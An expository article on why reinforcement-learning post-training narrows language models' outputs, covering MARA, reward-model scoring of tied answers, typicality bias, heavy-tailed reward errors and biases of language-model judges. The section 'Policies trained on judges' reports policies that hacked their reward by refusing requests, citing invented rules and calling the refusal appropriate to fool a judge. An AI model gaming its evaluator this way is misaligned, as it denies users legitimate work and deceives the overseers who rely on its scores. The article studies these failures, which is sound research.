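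*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a different correction: dividing an outcome's reward by the policy's current probability of producing it, which makes probabilities proportional to rewards. Two outcomes with rewards of 1.00 and 0.99 would then have probabilities of 50.3% and 49.7%. This method needs no threshold, but a mediocre answer with a reward of 0.5 would be half as common as an excellent one with a reward of 1.

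### Results with numbers, chat and molecules

On the random-integer task, the model learned in many MARA runs to answer "1" and "2" about equally often while earning nearly the full reward. MARA worked with both the reverse and forward KL penalties.

The chat experiment is closer to ordinary preference training. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on 10,000 English prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, using a four-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. They generated ten responses to each prompt in a curated NoveltyBench set and scored the responses with a larger reward model not used in training.

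| Model | Training reward | Separate reward model | EAD | Embedding distance | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.94 | 1.166 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.317 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.280 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.451 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.604 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

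MARA did best on the separate reward model and on EAD, which measures variety in wording. Its forward version also gave 0.74 more distinct answers than RLOO, about twice the standard error of the difference. The reverse version's lead of 0.26 could be due to chance. Neither version recovered any of the embedding distance lost in training.

This was also an easy case because GRPO and RLOO had barely reduced the number of distinct answers, leaving little collapse to repair. The GRPO run on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, by contrast, cut that number by more than half. A trial of MARA on a model that had narrowed that much would be more informative.

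The third experiment used a chemical language model, which writes molecules as strings of text. The reward, between 0 and 1, combined predicted binding to a target protein, general suitability as a drug, a limit on hydrogen-bond donors, and whether a planning program could find a way to make the molecule. Each run could score up to 10,000 molecules. GX-Chen and colleagues added MARA to REINVENT, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for designing molecules, and averaged the results over five runs.

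On the main task, REINVENT found 6,569 unique molecules with a reward of at least 0.80, and MARA found 6,834. At a threshold of 0.85, REINVENT found 1,614 and MARA found 1,796. MARA also needed fewer attempts to find its first hundred at that threshold, 3,654 compared with 4,114. On a harder version of the task, which allowed only one common type of reaction, REINVENT found 1,098 molecules at 0.85 and MARA found 1,235. However, MARA's molecules weren't more different from one another. Those above 0.80 on the main task formed 59 structurally distinct clusters, compared with 67 for REINVENT.

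These gains also depended on sigma, the REINVENT setting that controls how much weight the reward gets. When sigma was doubled, REINVENT found slightly more molecules above 0.85 than MARA on both tasks. MARA seems to help the search a little at some settings, mainly by increasing the number of good molecules rather than their range.

### The threshold and the scorer above it

MARA replaces many small, arbitrary distinctions between responses with one large distinction at the threshold τ. At β = 0.001 and τ = 0.98, a response that scores 0.98 shares fully in the top probability, while one that scores 0.979 keeps its own reward. If the anchor scored 1.00 and was equally likely under the reference model, the second response's odds against it are about 1 to a billion. A reward error of 0.001 at the threshold can therefore still determine whether a response gets the top probability or almost none.

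The threshold is easy to set for a reward with a known range, such as one that is always 0 or 1. For learned rewards, GX-Chen and colleagues suggest an upper percentile of the scores in each batch. Bradley-Terry scores have no common zero point across prompts, so if a batch mixes prompts, every response to one prompt could count as good just because that prompt's scores run high. If the percentile covers only the responses to a single prompt, some of them always count as good, even when all of them are wrong. A percentile that suits a request for cat names would also be far too generous for a question about the capital of New Zealand.

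For responses above the threshold, MARA relies entirely on the reward model's scores being right. GX-Chen and colleagues show that with the reverse KL penalty, MARA has the same effect as calculating the penalty for each of these responses as if it were as likely under the reference model as the anchor. This reduces the penalty for high-scoring responses, most of all for those least likely under the reference model. Some of those will be excellent, but others will be odd texts that the reward model overrates, which the penalty is meant to discourage. The higher scores from the separate reward model suggest that the chat experiment didn't produce many of these overrated texts.

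Like the entropy terms in preference matching, the bonus does not depend on what responses mean. If each extra token has a probability of about one half under the reference model, a response 100 tokens longer than the anchor gets a bonus of about 0.07 at β = 0.001, seven times the gap that separated the two integers. A policy that gave every good string the same probability would mostly produce long responses, because there are far more of them.

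## Do reward models recognize equally good answers, and what text do they score highest?

When β is small, a score difference of one hundredth can decide which of two good answers a policy gives. The variety of a policy's answers therefore depends on how far apart reward models score answers that people like about equally, and on which of those answers score higher. Scoring errors that favored a different kind of answer on each prompt would not push the policy towards any one kind overall, but if reward models consistently give higher scores to familiar text, training makes every response more conventional.

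### Scores for open-ended answers

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested scorers on 50 prompts from real chatbot conversations, none with a single right answer. One asks for a two-sentence advertisement for a mobile car-cleaning service. To vary the ideas annotators saw, the researchers sorted a large pool of responses to each prompt from many language models into 15 clusters and took one response from each. Twenty-five people rated each response from 1 to 5, giving 18,750 ratings. For 500 pairs of responses, 25 people also judged which was better, or whether they were about equal.

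Jiang and colleagues compared the average human ratings with three kinds of automatic score. Six scores came from leading reward models. Four came from two language-model judges, GPT-4o and Prometheus (an open model trained for grading), each given two sets of instructions. The rest measured a response's predictability, as the negative of its perplexity, under 56 language models. The table shows the average correlations with the human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

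| Responses compared | Reward models | Judges | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 750 | 0.330 | 0.305 | 0.361 |
| The 40% closest in human rating, chosen within each prompt | 0.300 | 0.226 | 0.341 |
| The 40% closest in human rating, chosen across all prompts | 0.096 | 0.121 | 0.149 |
| The 90 with the most varied ratings | 0.228 | 0.254 | 0.045 |
| The 30 with the most varied ratings | −0.073 | 0.070 | −0.108 |

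Even on the full set, agreement is modest, ranging from 0.08 to 0.46 across the reward models. Pooling the prompts may explain some of this, because Bradley-Terry scores have no common zero point across prompts. Comparing pairs of responses to the same prompt avoids that problem, but the six reward models still averaged only about 0.20.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that scorers agree less with people when answers are similar in quality or when annotators disagree. The evidence on disagreement is mixed, and the result depends on the measure used. On the 30 responses with the largest share of annotators outside the majority, the reward models' correlation was 0.378, higher than on the full set. A correlation over 30 responses can easily be off by 0.2 by chance.

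The correlation drops for similar answers partly because choosing answers with similar ratings removes most of the differences that scores could track. If a scorer with a correlation of 0.33 made errors of the same size throughout, halving the spread of the human ratings would lower its correlation to about 0.17. This effect may explain why the drop was much larger when the similar answers came from all prompts together, since that selection also removes the differences between prompts. An average of 25 ratings is also uncertain by about 0.2 points if individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1, so small differences between averages are partly noise, which no scorer could predict.

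Correlations also don't measure the size of the gaps between scores, which matters most for variety. Multiplying every score by 100 would not change any correlation in the table, but it would make the optimal policy far narrower. Jiang and colleagues argue that reward models give equally good answers different scores, which leads policies to overvalue one of them. They may well be right, but their figures don't show how far apart the scores are. Skywork's margin of about 1.15 on pairs that most annotators called a tie is more direct evidence, though random error inflates it.

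### The Ties subset of RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes a test of how reward models space their scores. Most of the benchmark's prompts have one right answer, but its Ties subset has 102 handmade prompts, many with several equally correct answers. For example, the prompt "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven. A good reward model should score all seven colors above every wrong answer without strongly preferring one of them.

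The Ties score is a weighted combination of two checks. The first is whether every correct answer outscores every wrong one. The second is whether the gap between the lowest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring correct answers. Suppose red scores 5, violet scores 3, the other rainbow colors fall in between, and the best wrong answer, brown, scores 2. The reward model passes the first check but fails the second, because red leads violet by 2 while violet leads brown by only 1. If the best wrong answer scored 0 instead, the model would pass both.

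A policy trained on those passing scores could still lose nearly all its variety. Red scores 2 points higher than violet, which at β = 0.1 multiplies its odds relative to violet by exp(20), or about 485 million. The second check compares one gap with another, so the overall scale of the scores doesn't affect it.

The comparison still helps show whether any single β could remove wrong answers without removing most of the right ones. With the same passing scores and β set to 2, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of red over violet by 2.7, which leaves plenty of variety, but it multiplies the odds of violet over brown by only 4.5. If violet led brown by 20 instead of 3, the second factor would be about 22,000. A reward model therefore has to pass the second check by a wide margin for one β to remove wrong answers and keep most of the right ones.

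In the published results, the 21 models with the best overall scores scored between 67 and 91 out of 100 on Ties. Two language-model judges from the LMUnit family did best, with 90.6 and 90.1. The overall leader, an eight-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, scored 81.2, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used as a judge, scored 67.2. These models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may do better, but some later studies leave out the Ties subset, so their benchmark scores don't measure performance on ties. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), for example, excluded it because it didn't fit the evaluation setting, and Thies and colleagues left it out of their calibration test.

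Malik and colleagues also trained their own reward models, and their scores on Ties, which measure how well a model recognizes equally good answers, varied widely with the training data and the starting model. The best reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 62.4 with one preference dataset, 56.0 with another and 87.6 with both together. A model built on Tulu 3 8B SFT with the same combined data scored 60.6.

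Language-model judges have a different weakness. When Malik and colleagues asked them to rate each response from 1 to 10, the judges often gave several responses the same grade. Equal grades preserve whatever variety the reference model has, but coarse grades can also hide real differences in quality.

It is unknown whether a better Ties score leads to a more varied policy. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses on tests of mathematics, programming, factual knowledge and instruction following. Ties scores predicted performance on these tests less well than scores on most other parts of the benchmark did. None of the tests rewards variety, so this result is only weak evidence about how well Ties scores predict it.

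### Why familiar answers may score higher

Zhang, Yu and colleagues proposed in *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) that human annotators have a typicality bias, meaning they prefer text that is familiar and easy to process, as psychologists have found people do in other settings. If so, annotators choosing between two equally good stories will more often pick the more conventional one, and the reward model will learn to score it higher. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) concludes from this that the narrowing comes partly from the data, not just from the training algorithm.

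To express this mathematically, they split the learned reward into true quality and a bonus for being likely under the reference model:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)

where α is the strength of the bias. Substituting this into the formula for the KL-regularized optimum gives

π_opt(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r_true(y)/β) × exp((α/β) log π_ref(y))

The last factor is just π_ref(y) raised to the power α/β, so

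π_opt(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

When two answers have equal true quality, the final factor cancels, and their odds under the optimal policy are the reference odds raised to the power 1 + α/β. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the power is 6, so if the reference model gives one answer twice as often as the other, the optimal policy gives it 2⁶ = 64 times as often.

If a reward model gave equally good answers the same score, training would leave their relative odds as they were in the reference model. Typicality bias always gives the more common answer a slightly higher score, so training raises the reference distribution over these answers to a power above 1. This works like lowering the temperature across all the answers, and probability concentrates on those that were already common.

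Suppose a pretrained model asked for a metaphor about time compares time to a river half the time and to each of ten other things 5% of the time. Squaring these probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 would raise the river's share to 91%. If they were raised to the sixth power instead, the other ten together would appear about once in 100,000 responses.

### How large is alpha?

Zhang, Yu and colleagues estimated α from HelpSteer, a dataset in which annotators rate each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, and used a Bradley-Terry model to measure how strongly the difference in log-likelihood predicted which response people found more helpful. The estimate was 0.57 using likelihoods from Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5 Base, each ±0.07.

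These estimates use the average log-likelihood per token, whereas the formula uses the log probability of the whole response. An α of 0.57 would be too large for whole responses. If each token has a probability of about one half, a response 20 tokens longer than another would lose about 7.9 points of reward, and annotators would choose the shorter one more than 99.9% of the time. The estimate is more believable on the per-token scale, where a response whose tokens are on average e (about 2.7) times as likely as the other's wins about 64% of comparisons.

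The difference in scale greatly changes the result. If the reward contains α times the average log probability per token, the power for responses of N tokens is 1 + α/(βN) instead of 1 + α/β. The table shows how reference odds of 2 to 1 change when α is 0.5.

| β | Bias on the whole response's log probability | Bias on the per-token average, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 to 1 | 2.01 to 1 |
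| 0.1 | 64 to 1 | 2.07 to 1 |
| 0.01 | about 2 × 10¹⁵ to 1 | 2.8 to 1 |
| 0.001 | over 10¹⁵⁰ to 1 | 64 to 1 |

For a 100-token answer at β = 0.1, typicality bias of the measured size would barely change the odds. The 64-to-1 result would require β = 0.001, the value GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common. The two columns would be the same for a one-token answer, such as a random digit, but the estimate may not apply to answers that short because most HelpSteer responses are much longer.

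The estimate also has several possible confounders. Two responses with the same correctness rating can still differ in clarity, completeness or relevance, all of which could make a response both more helpful and more predictable. One may also be somewhat more correct than the other, because a five-point scale is coarse. Length could affect the estimate too, since later tokens are usually easier to predict and annotators may prefer longer answers for their detail. Controlling for length and for the dataset's other ratings, such as coherence, would remove some of these effects. A cleaner test would be to write the same answer in a more and a less conventional way and ask people to compare the two.

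### Other evidence of a pull towards predictable text

The ratings that Jiang and colleagues collected support the same conclusion. An answer's predictability to language models agreed with human ratings slightly better than reward model scores did. The difference was larger for pairs, where correlations ranged from 0.31 to 0.46 across all 56 language models but reached at most 0.40 for the reward models and 0.24 for the judges. Among the 60% of pairs that people found most similar in quality, the language models' correlations were still roughly 0.15 to 0.33.

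This supports the idea that people tend to prefer predictable text, but not necessarily because it is predictable. The responses came from models of very different ability, and weaker models may write text that is both worse and less predictable. Predictability also had almost no correlation with ratings of the 90 responses people disagreed about most, where one might expect a preference for predictable text to matter. A reward model that tracked people's preferences well would inherit any such preference, but these reward models tracked them rather poorly.

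A preference for familiar text can also come from the language model that a reward model is built on. Malik and colleagues collected responses to 977 prompts from eight language models and ranked them with reward models built on Tulu, Llama or Qwen. Reward models tended to rank responses from their own family higher than other reward models did. The effect was slight, but it remained when Malik and colleagues separated the reward models by training data, so the annotators' tastes probably don't explain all of it.

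This matters because developers often have good reason to use the same family for both models. When Malik and colleagues trained a Tulu policy with a reward model built on Llama, the policy did worse on their tests than with a Tulu-based one. A matching reward model avoids that loss, but it may also give a small bonus to the kind of text the policy already writes. (Whether language-model judges favor predictable text is a separate matter, since nobody needs to fit them to human preferences.)

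Finished assistants give conventional answers, but that alone doesn't show that typicality bias is responsible. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. A river appeared in 80.5% of the responses. The next most common image, a sculptor, appeared in 18.4%, and some responses offered several images. But the river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, and nobody has measured how often people would choose it under the same conditions, so the models may have chosen it more often than people would or about as often.

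The same experiments suggest that the model can still produce less typical answers. Across 12 topics, the most common idea accounted for 48% of the responses that could be assigned to an idea. The most effective rewordings of the prompt, such as telling the model to be a poet who avoids clichés, lowered that share to about 35%, although more responses became too hard to classify. This is consistent with a policy that has sharpened its distribution but can still produce the alternatives. *Verbalized Sampling* proposes a remedy that also relies on those alternatives being available. The user asks for, say, five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, then draws one from the list.

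### Errors at the top of the scale

Scoring errors can create narrow peaks even when the reward model has no preference for familiar text, and the severity of these peaks depends on how quickly large errors become rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) compares light-tailed errors, whose frequency falls at least exponentially with their size, with heavy-tailed errors, whose frequency falls more slowly. Suppose errors alone give a response a 1 in M² chance of scoring above M. A policy that moves 1% of its probability to responses scoring above 10,000 gains about 100 points of average reward, but its KL divergence from the reference model is only 0.13. If the chance were exp(−M) instead, the divergence would be about 100. With heavy tails, a policy can move ever smaller amounts of probability to responses with ever larger errors, so its reward grows without limit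 while its KL divergence shrinks towards zero. Kwa and colleagues prove that some policies can then get arbitrarily high reward without being any more useful than the reference model. With light-tailed errors, weakening the KL penalty lets the optimal policy become arbitrarily useful. They measured the tails of real reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error, but they warn that future sources of reward may be different.

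Light-tailed errors in the reward can reduce the variety of answers even when they don't reduce their usefulness. Suppose 1,000 equally good answers are equally likely under the reference model, and each score has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.2. At β = 0.1, the effective number of answers (the exponential of the policy's entropy) falls from 1,000 to about 135, while average quality stays the same because all the answers are equally good. If the errors are independent from prompt to prompt, they lower diversity within each prompt without creating a common style. A consistent preference for familiar text can also lower diversity across prompts, because it favors the same stock phrases and layouts everywhere.

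## Language-model judges as the source of reward

A reward model learns to score responses from recorded preferences. Developers can instead ask a language model which response is better, or how good one is. This judge needs no new human labels, and developers can change its criteria by rewriting its instructions. They often use judges as the source of reward for tasks with no checkable answer, such as creative writing. If judges consistently favor one kind of text, policies trained on their judgments may drift towards it, whether or not people prefer it.

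### How a verdict becomes a reward

In the simplest kind of verdict, the judge reads two responses and picks the better one. A response's reward can then be the share of comparisons it wins. Some judges must choose A or B. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists other forms that allow a tie, an "unclear", or several degrees of preference.

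A judge can also grade one response at a time. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used whole-number grades from 0 to 9. To get a finer reward, they averaged the possible grades, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it. If the judge gives a 7 a probability of 60% and an 8 a probability of 40%, the reward is 7.4.

Rubrics split the grade into separate criteria. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, describe the usual version, in which the judge marks each criterion true or false and the reward is

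sum of the weights of the criteria met / sum of all positive weights

If three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2, a response that meets the first two earns 0.8. Criteria that describe faults have negative weights.

Finally, a judge can label preference pairs, which developers use to fit a reward model or to run DPO. Wei, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models*, had several prompted models debate the merits of Chinese greetings and obtained 7,896 pairs from 10,000 user requests. A reward model fitted to such pairs learns the judges' preferences and can exaggerate them, as it does with single human labels.

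A judge can make a policy more conventional only if it consistently favors certain text and that text tends to be machine-like or similar to the judge's own. Training must also move the policy towards such text.

### How stable are the verdicts?

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four open families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) judge responses from all four. The judges compared each pair of responses in both orders, which gave 9,312 verdicts on 194 prompts. Swapping the order changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs.

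Random error alone can't explain so many reversals. If a judge picks a certain response with probability p regardless of order, two independent verdicts disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50%. The judges also chose the response shown first 77.8% of the time. Together with the reversal rate, this implies that in nearly all the reversed pairs, the judge picked whichever response came first.

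A judge's bias toward the response in a particular position is stable, but it isn't a preference for any kind of text. Developers can cancel it by showing the judge each pair in both orders and averaging the results. The preferences that remain are the ones that could steer a policy.

### Self-preference under better controls

In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that language models favored their own news summaries, and that this preference correlated with how well they recognized their own writing. But a model may favor its own summary because that summary is better, so later studies looked only at cases where the judge's own response was worse.

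Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that a judge that got a question wrong is probably also bad at grading answers to it, so it may vote for its own answer by guessing rather than out of self-preference. As a control, they replaced the judge's inferior response with another model's inferior response to the same question. They counted only the extra probability the judge gave to its own response as self-preference.

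They repeated four earlier studies in this way, using 37,448 evaluation pairs. Only 10.4% of the originally measured self-preference exceeded the control. On one set of news summaries, GPT-4 had favored its own inferior summary 47% of the time, 23 points less often than it favored other models' inferior summaries. Qwen2.5-72B still showed bias on a general-knowledge test, where it voted for its own wrong answers 62% of the time, 19 points above the control. On subjective tasks, other language models decided which response was worse, so the results would not reveal a preference shared by all the models.

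Results for newer judges are similar. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) compares the scores ten recent models gave their own responses with the scores they gave other models' responses. Without controls, three judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored their own responses significantly higher, and two scored them significantly lower. Adding controls eliminated the apparent self-preference.

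A judge's preference for its own model family seems more robust. Its support for that family depends partly on how good the family's responses are, so Awuni and colleagues compared how much support the same responses got from different judges. Every family got more support from its own judge than from the other three, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Controlling for quality with human verdicts barely changed the effect.

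Much of the judges' preference for text from their own model family seems related to familiarity. Judges gave each token of their own family's text about twice the probability they gave each token of other families' text. Adding this difference to the statistical model reduced the family effect by 61%, though that doesn't prove familiarity causes the preference.

In training, a judge's bonus for the author's model family cancels, because all the responses that a policy generates for a prompt have the same author. A bonus for familiar text still has an effect, because some of those responses are more familiar to the judge than others. Even a small bonus could matter. If a judge prefers the more familiar of two responses 55% to 45%, a Bradley-Terry reward model fitted accurately to its verdicts would lead to an 88–12 split between them at β = 0.1, assuming equal reference probabilities.

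### Human stories and machine stories

Fiction allows a more direct test of whether judges favor machine-like text. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, collected 100 stories from a Reddit writing forum and 100 from five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. People and one open-weight judge rated the stories on 11 qualities without knowing their source. The table gives some of the average ratings out of 5.

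| Quality | People: human stories | People: AI stories | Judge: human stories | Judge: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |

People rated the AI and human stories about equally on nine of the 11 qualities and slightly preferred the AI stories on authenticity and elaboration. The language-model judge rated the AI stories significantly higher on all 11. It also tended to rate stories as less original when their text was harder for it to predict. Its ratings of surprise for the human stories were almost uncorrelated with people's ratings (a rank correlation of 0.01).

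This is good evidence that one judge favored machine-written stories more than people did. It's less clear that predictability was the reason, since the human and AI stories answered different prompts and probably differed in polish. People can have this preference too. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), people compared imitations of well-known authors written by trained writers and by prompted models. Experts preferred the human writing in 82.7% of cases, but lay readers consistently preferred the AI writing. A reward model fitted to ordinary users' choices could therefore have much the same bias.

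A judge's preference for AI stories over human ones is also weak evidence of how it would rank several AI stories, which is what it does in training. The judge in Tutone and colleagues' experiment gave all 100 AI stories a 5 for creativity. If a policy's stories all received the same score, the reward would not steer the policy toward any of them.

A judge that reads one response at a time also doesn't penalize repetition. It may rate a story about Dr. Amelia as original if it hasn't seen the other 99 stories about her. In *AI is Misled by GenAI*, Urban, Kmoníčková and Urban describe a "creativity paradox" in which raters often find the outputs of language models highly original, even though those outputs vary less than human ones.

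### One model family as writer and as judge

In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested whether judges prefer the more predictable of two model-written stories, and whether post-training strengthens that preference. They used two open families of seven-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, whose developers released a checkpoint after each training stage. Every checkpoint wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts and also served as a judge.

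A story's surprise score is its average negative log probability per token under another model, so a lower score means a more predictable story. Post-training made both families' stories more predictable. When the other family's pretrained model scored them, surprise fell by 7.0–9.2% for OLMo-2's stories and by 24–25% for Zephyr's. Nearly all of this drop came during supervised fine-tuning, and DPO added nothing to it. When each family's own fully trained model scored the stories, however, surprise fell further after DPO.

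To measure taste, Nik Khah and Bahreini showed each judge 200 pairs of stories from the other model family, in both orders, and recorded the probability it gave to each choice. They then estimated how this probability changed with the difference in surprise scores, holding length fixed. When asked which story was better, the pretrained OLMo-2 judge favoured the more predictable one by about 2.3 percentage points on an average pair. After all its training, it favoured the more predictable story by about 2.8 points. Zephyr's judges slightly favoured the less predictable story, and did so more strongly after DPO.

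Post-training therefore changed the models' writing much more clearly than their preferences as judges. The data do not rule out some growth in the preference for predictable stories, since the upper 95% bound on this growth for any trained judge was 2.7 points on an average pair and about 5 on the most dissimilar pairs. The result also concerns only the change in preference, not its overall level. OLMo-2's judges leaned towards predictable stories at every stage, although only the pretrained judge's lean was statistically distinguishable from zero. At β = 0.1, a lean of 2.3 points would turn an even split into about 72–28 in favour of predictable stories.

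Training changed other habits more. When asked which story was more *creative*, the judges gave more weight to length after training, and all the trained judges failed a basic check of whether they preferred a story to the same words in scrambled order. One chose the scrambled version 87% of the time. Every judge passed this check when asked which was *better*. A developer who uses a small judge to reward creativity could therefore end up rewarding something else.

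The experiment was limited to two small model families and ten prompts, and no judge evaluated stories from its own family. Each pair also compared stories from different training stages, so a preference for predictable writing is hard to separate from a preference for later-stage writing. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to create pairs without this problem by raising the sampling temperature to 1.3, but some of the less predictable stories no longer made sense, so a judge would be right to reject them.

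### Policies trained on judges

A judge's preferences alone don't predict what a policy will learn from it. Liu and colleagues trained small judges to imitate a larger one, gpt-oss-120b, and then used them to train three policies. Some judges reasoned before grading and others graded immediately. Policies trained on the judges that didn't reason first earned increasingly high rewards from those judges, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell.

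Policies trained with rewards from the reasoning judges scored well with the larger judge by deceiving it. They learned to refuse a request, cite an invented rule, and describe the refusal as appropriate. A Llama-3.1-8B policy that did this beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on the creative-writing part of a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1.

Using a stock reply that works for many requests severely reduces variety across prompts, but here it came from a weakness that several judges shared rather than a preference for conventional prose. The training also had no KL penalty to limit the drift. Liu and colleagues compared the policies' scores but did not measure how diverse the responses were.

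Wei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to write Chinese greetings, comparing a reward model with a judge that accepted or rejected each greeting. Human experts rated 57.6% of the starting model's greetings for major festivals as excellent, and 95.0% after reinforcement learning with the judge. Training with the reward model converged only after supervised fine-tuning, and the experts then rated 94.6% as excellent.

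Wei and colleagues conclude that training with the judge produced better greetings. But when both methods started from the same fine-tuned model, the reward model did slightly better, scoring 94.6% to the judge's 93.0% for major festivals and 91.2% to 90.2% for other occasions. Wei and colleagues assessed quality, including creativity, but not how much greetings for the same occasion differed. In theory, an accept-or-reject reward should leave more variety, because all accepted greetings earn the same reward. Some poor greetings would earn it too, since the judge accepted about 98% of good greetings and 27% of bad ones in a separate test.

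In an experiment from *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026), a Qwen judge rewarded Qwen2.5-3B for solving mathematics problems by different approaches, but the policy's approaches didn't become more varied. Before training, a GPT judge not used in the training found more diversity in the solutions than the Qwen judge did. Afterwards, the Qwen judge found more than the GPT judge. The policy had apparently learned to produce solutions that the Qwen judge in particular would rate as different.

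These results show that policies adapt to the quirks of their judges, but not whether a judge with more conventional taste also produces a more conventional policy. To find out, researchers would have to train copies of the same model, each with a different judge, using judges of similar accuracy but different taste. They could then compare the policies' style and diversity on the same prompts.

### Tied grades and forced choices

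The format of the judge's verdict also affects variety, regardless of which responses the judge scores highly. At the optimum, responses with equal rewards keep the same odds relative to each other as under the reference model. Such ties are common with true-or-false rubrics. For example, ten equally weighted criteria allow only 11 different rewards.

Zhang and colleagues counted the ties while training two small Qwen policies on medical and scientific questions. They sampled eight responses to each question and had either a small Qwen model or GPT-OSS-20B judge them. By default, the judge assessed one criterion at a time and wrote a critique before its verdict. The table gives the range across the eight combinations of policy, judge and subject.

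| How the judge gives its verdicts | Response pairs with equal rewards | Groups with all rewards equal |
|---|---|---|
| Critique, then verdict (default) | 26–38% | 3–8% |
| Verdict, then critique | 28–46% | 4–14% |
| Verdict only | 30–69% | 4–39% |
| All criteria in one call | 32–64% | 5–34% |

Zhang and colleagues found that replacing true-or-false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10 reduced the number of tied pairs in all eight settings and raised the policy's average test score in 10 of 16 comparisons. But fewer ties don't always mean better training. Writing the critique after the verdict gave the best test scores in 12 of 16 comparisons, despite producing more ties than the default in six of the eight settings. The study measured task performance but not the diversity of the policies' outputs.

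Tied scores protect variety but can also hide real differences in quality, and sometimes a judge hardly distinguishes between responses. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3 put at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores, so two ratings picked at random would match at least about a third of the time.

Ties in individual verdicts can also overstate the protection against narrowing. Suppose two responses differ on one criterion, which carries a tenth of the total weight. The judge samples its verdicts and marks the criterion as met 90% of the time for the first response and 70% for the second. Their rewards will be equal in 66% of paired calls, but their average rewards differ by 0.02. The optimal policy depends on the averages, so at β = 0.01 it multiplies the odds of the first response over the second by about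 7.4. Liu and colleagues used averaged grades, which build such small differences into every reward.

When the judge must always pick a winner, equally good stories can end up with widely spread win rates, like the five nearly identical images ranked by comparison. Allowing ties avoids this if the judge declares them when stories are equally good.

When a judge must pick a winner, showing it each pair of responses in both orders can reveal some ties. Awuni and colleagues gave each response half a win whenever the judge picked a different response after the order was reversed, which happened in more than half of the pairs. This keeps the judge's position bias from producing an arbitrary ranking, but it also discards real preferences too weak to overcome that bias.

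### When several models learn from the same judge

Training different models on the same judge can also make them more alike. Suppose one model suggests tea 30% of the time and another suggests it 70% of the time, with coffee as the only alternative. If they answer independently, they agree 42% of the time. If both are then trained with β at 0.1 on a judge that gives tea a reward 0.5 higher than coffee, at the optimum they suggest tea 98.5% and 99.7% of the time and agree 98% of the time.

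If the second model's judge instead preferred coffee by 0.5, that model would suggest tea only 1.5% of the time. Each model would still be very narrow, but the two would agree only about 3% of the time, and people who used both would hear of both drinks. Judges with different errors thus preserve some variety between models even when each model's own outputs become narrow.

Developers may unintentionally share a judge when they train on the same public preference dataset, because every policy trained on it can pick up the preferences of the model that labelled it. Tutone and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which models prepare the training data and grade the outputs, reinforcing each other's style. Their experiment tests a judge's ratings but does not test the loop. Liu and colleagues trained three different models with the same kinds of judges, which would be a suitable starting point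 for measuring whether the models' answers converge.

### Panels of judges

A panel replaces one judge with several. Awuni and colleagues' design uses one judge and one candidate from each of four model families. Judges' preference for their own family then cancels on average, because every candidate has one judge that favors it and three that don't. Other panels changed 18.5% of pairwise outcomes compared with this balanced panel. Even the full panel agreed with the consensus of two human annotators on only 57.1% of pairs, compared with 42.1% for always giving the most common verdict.

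Averaging also shrinks errors that differ between judges, but not those that they share. If each judge's error has variance s² and any two judges' errors have a correlation of ρ, the average over k judges has an error variance of

s² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / k)

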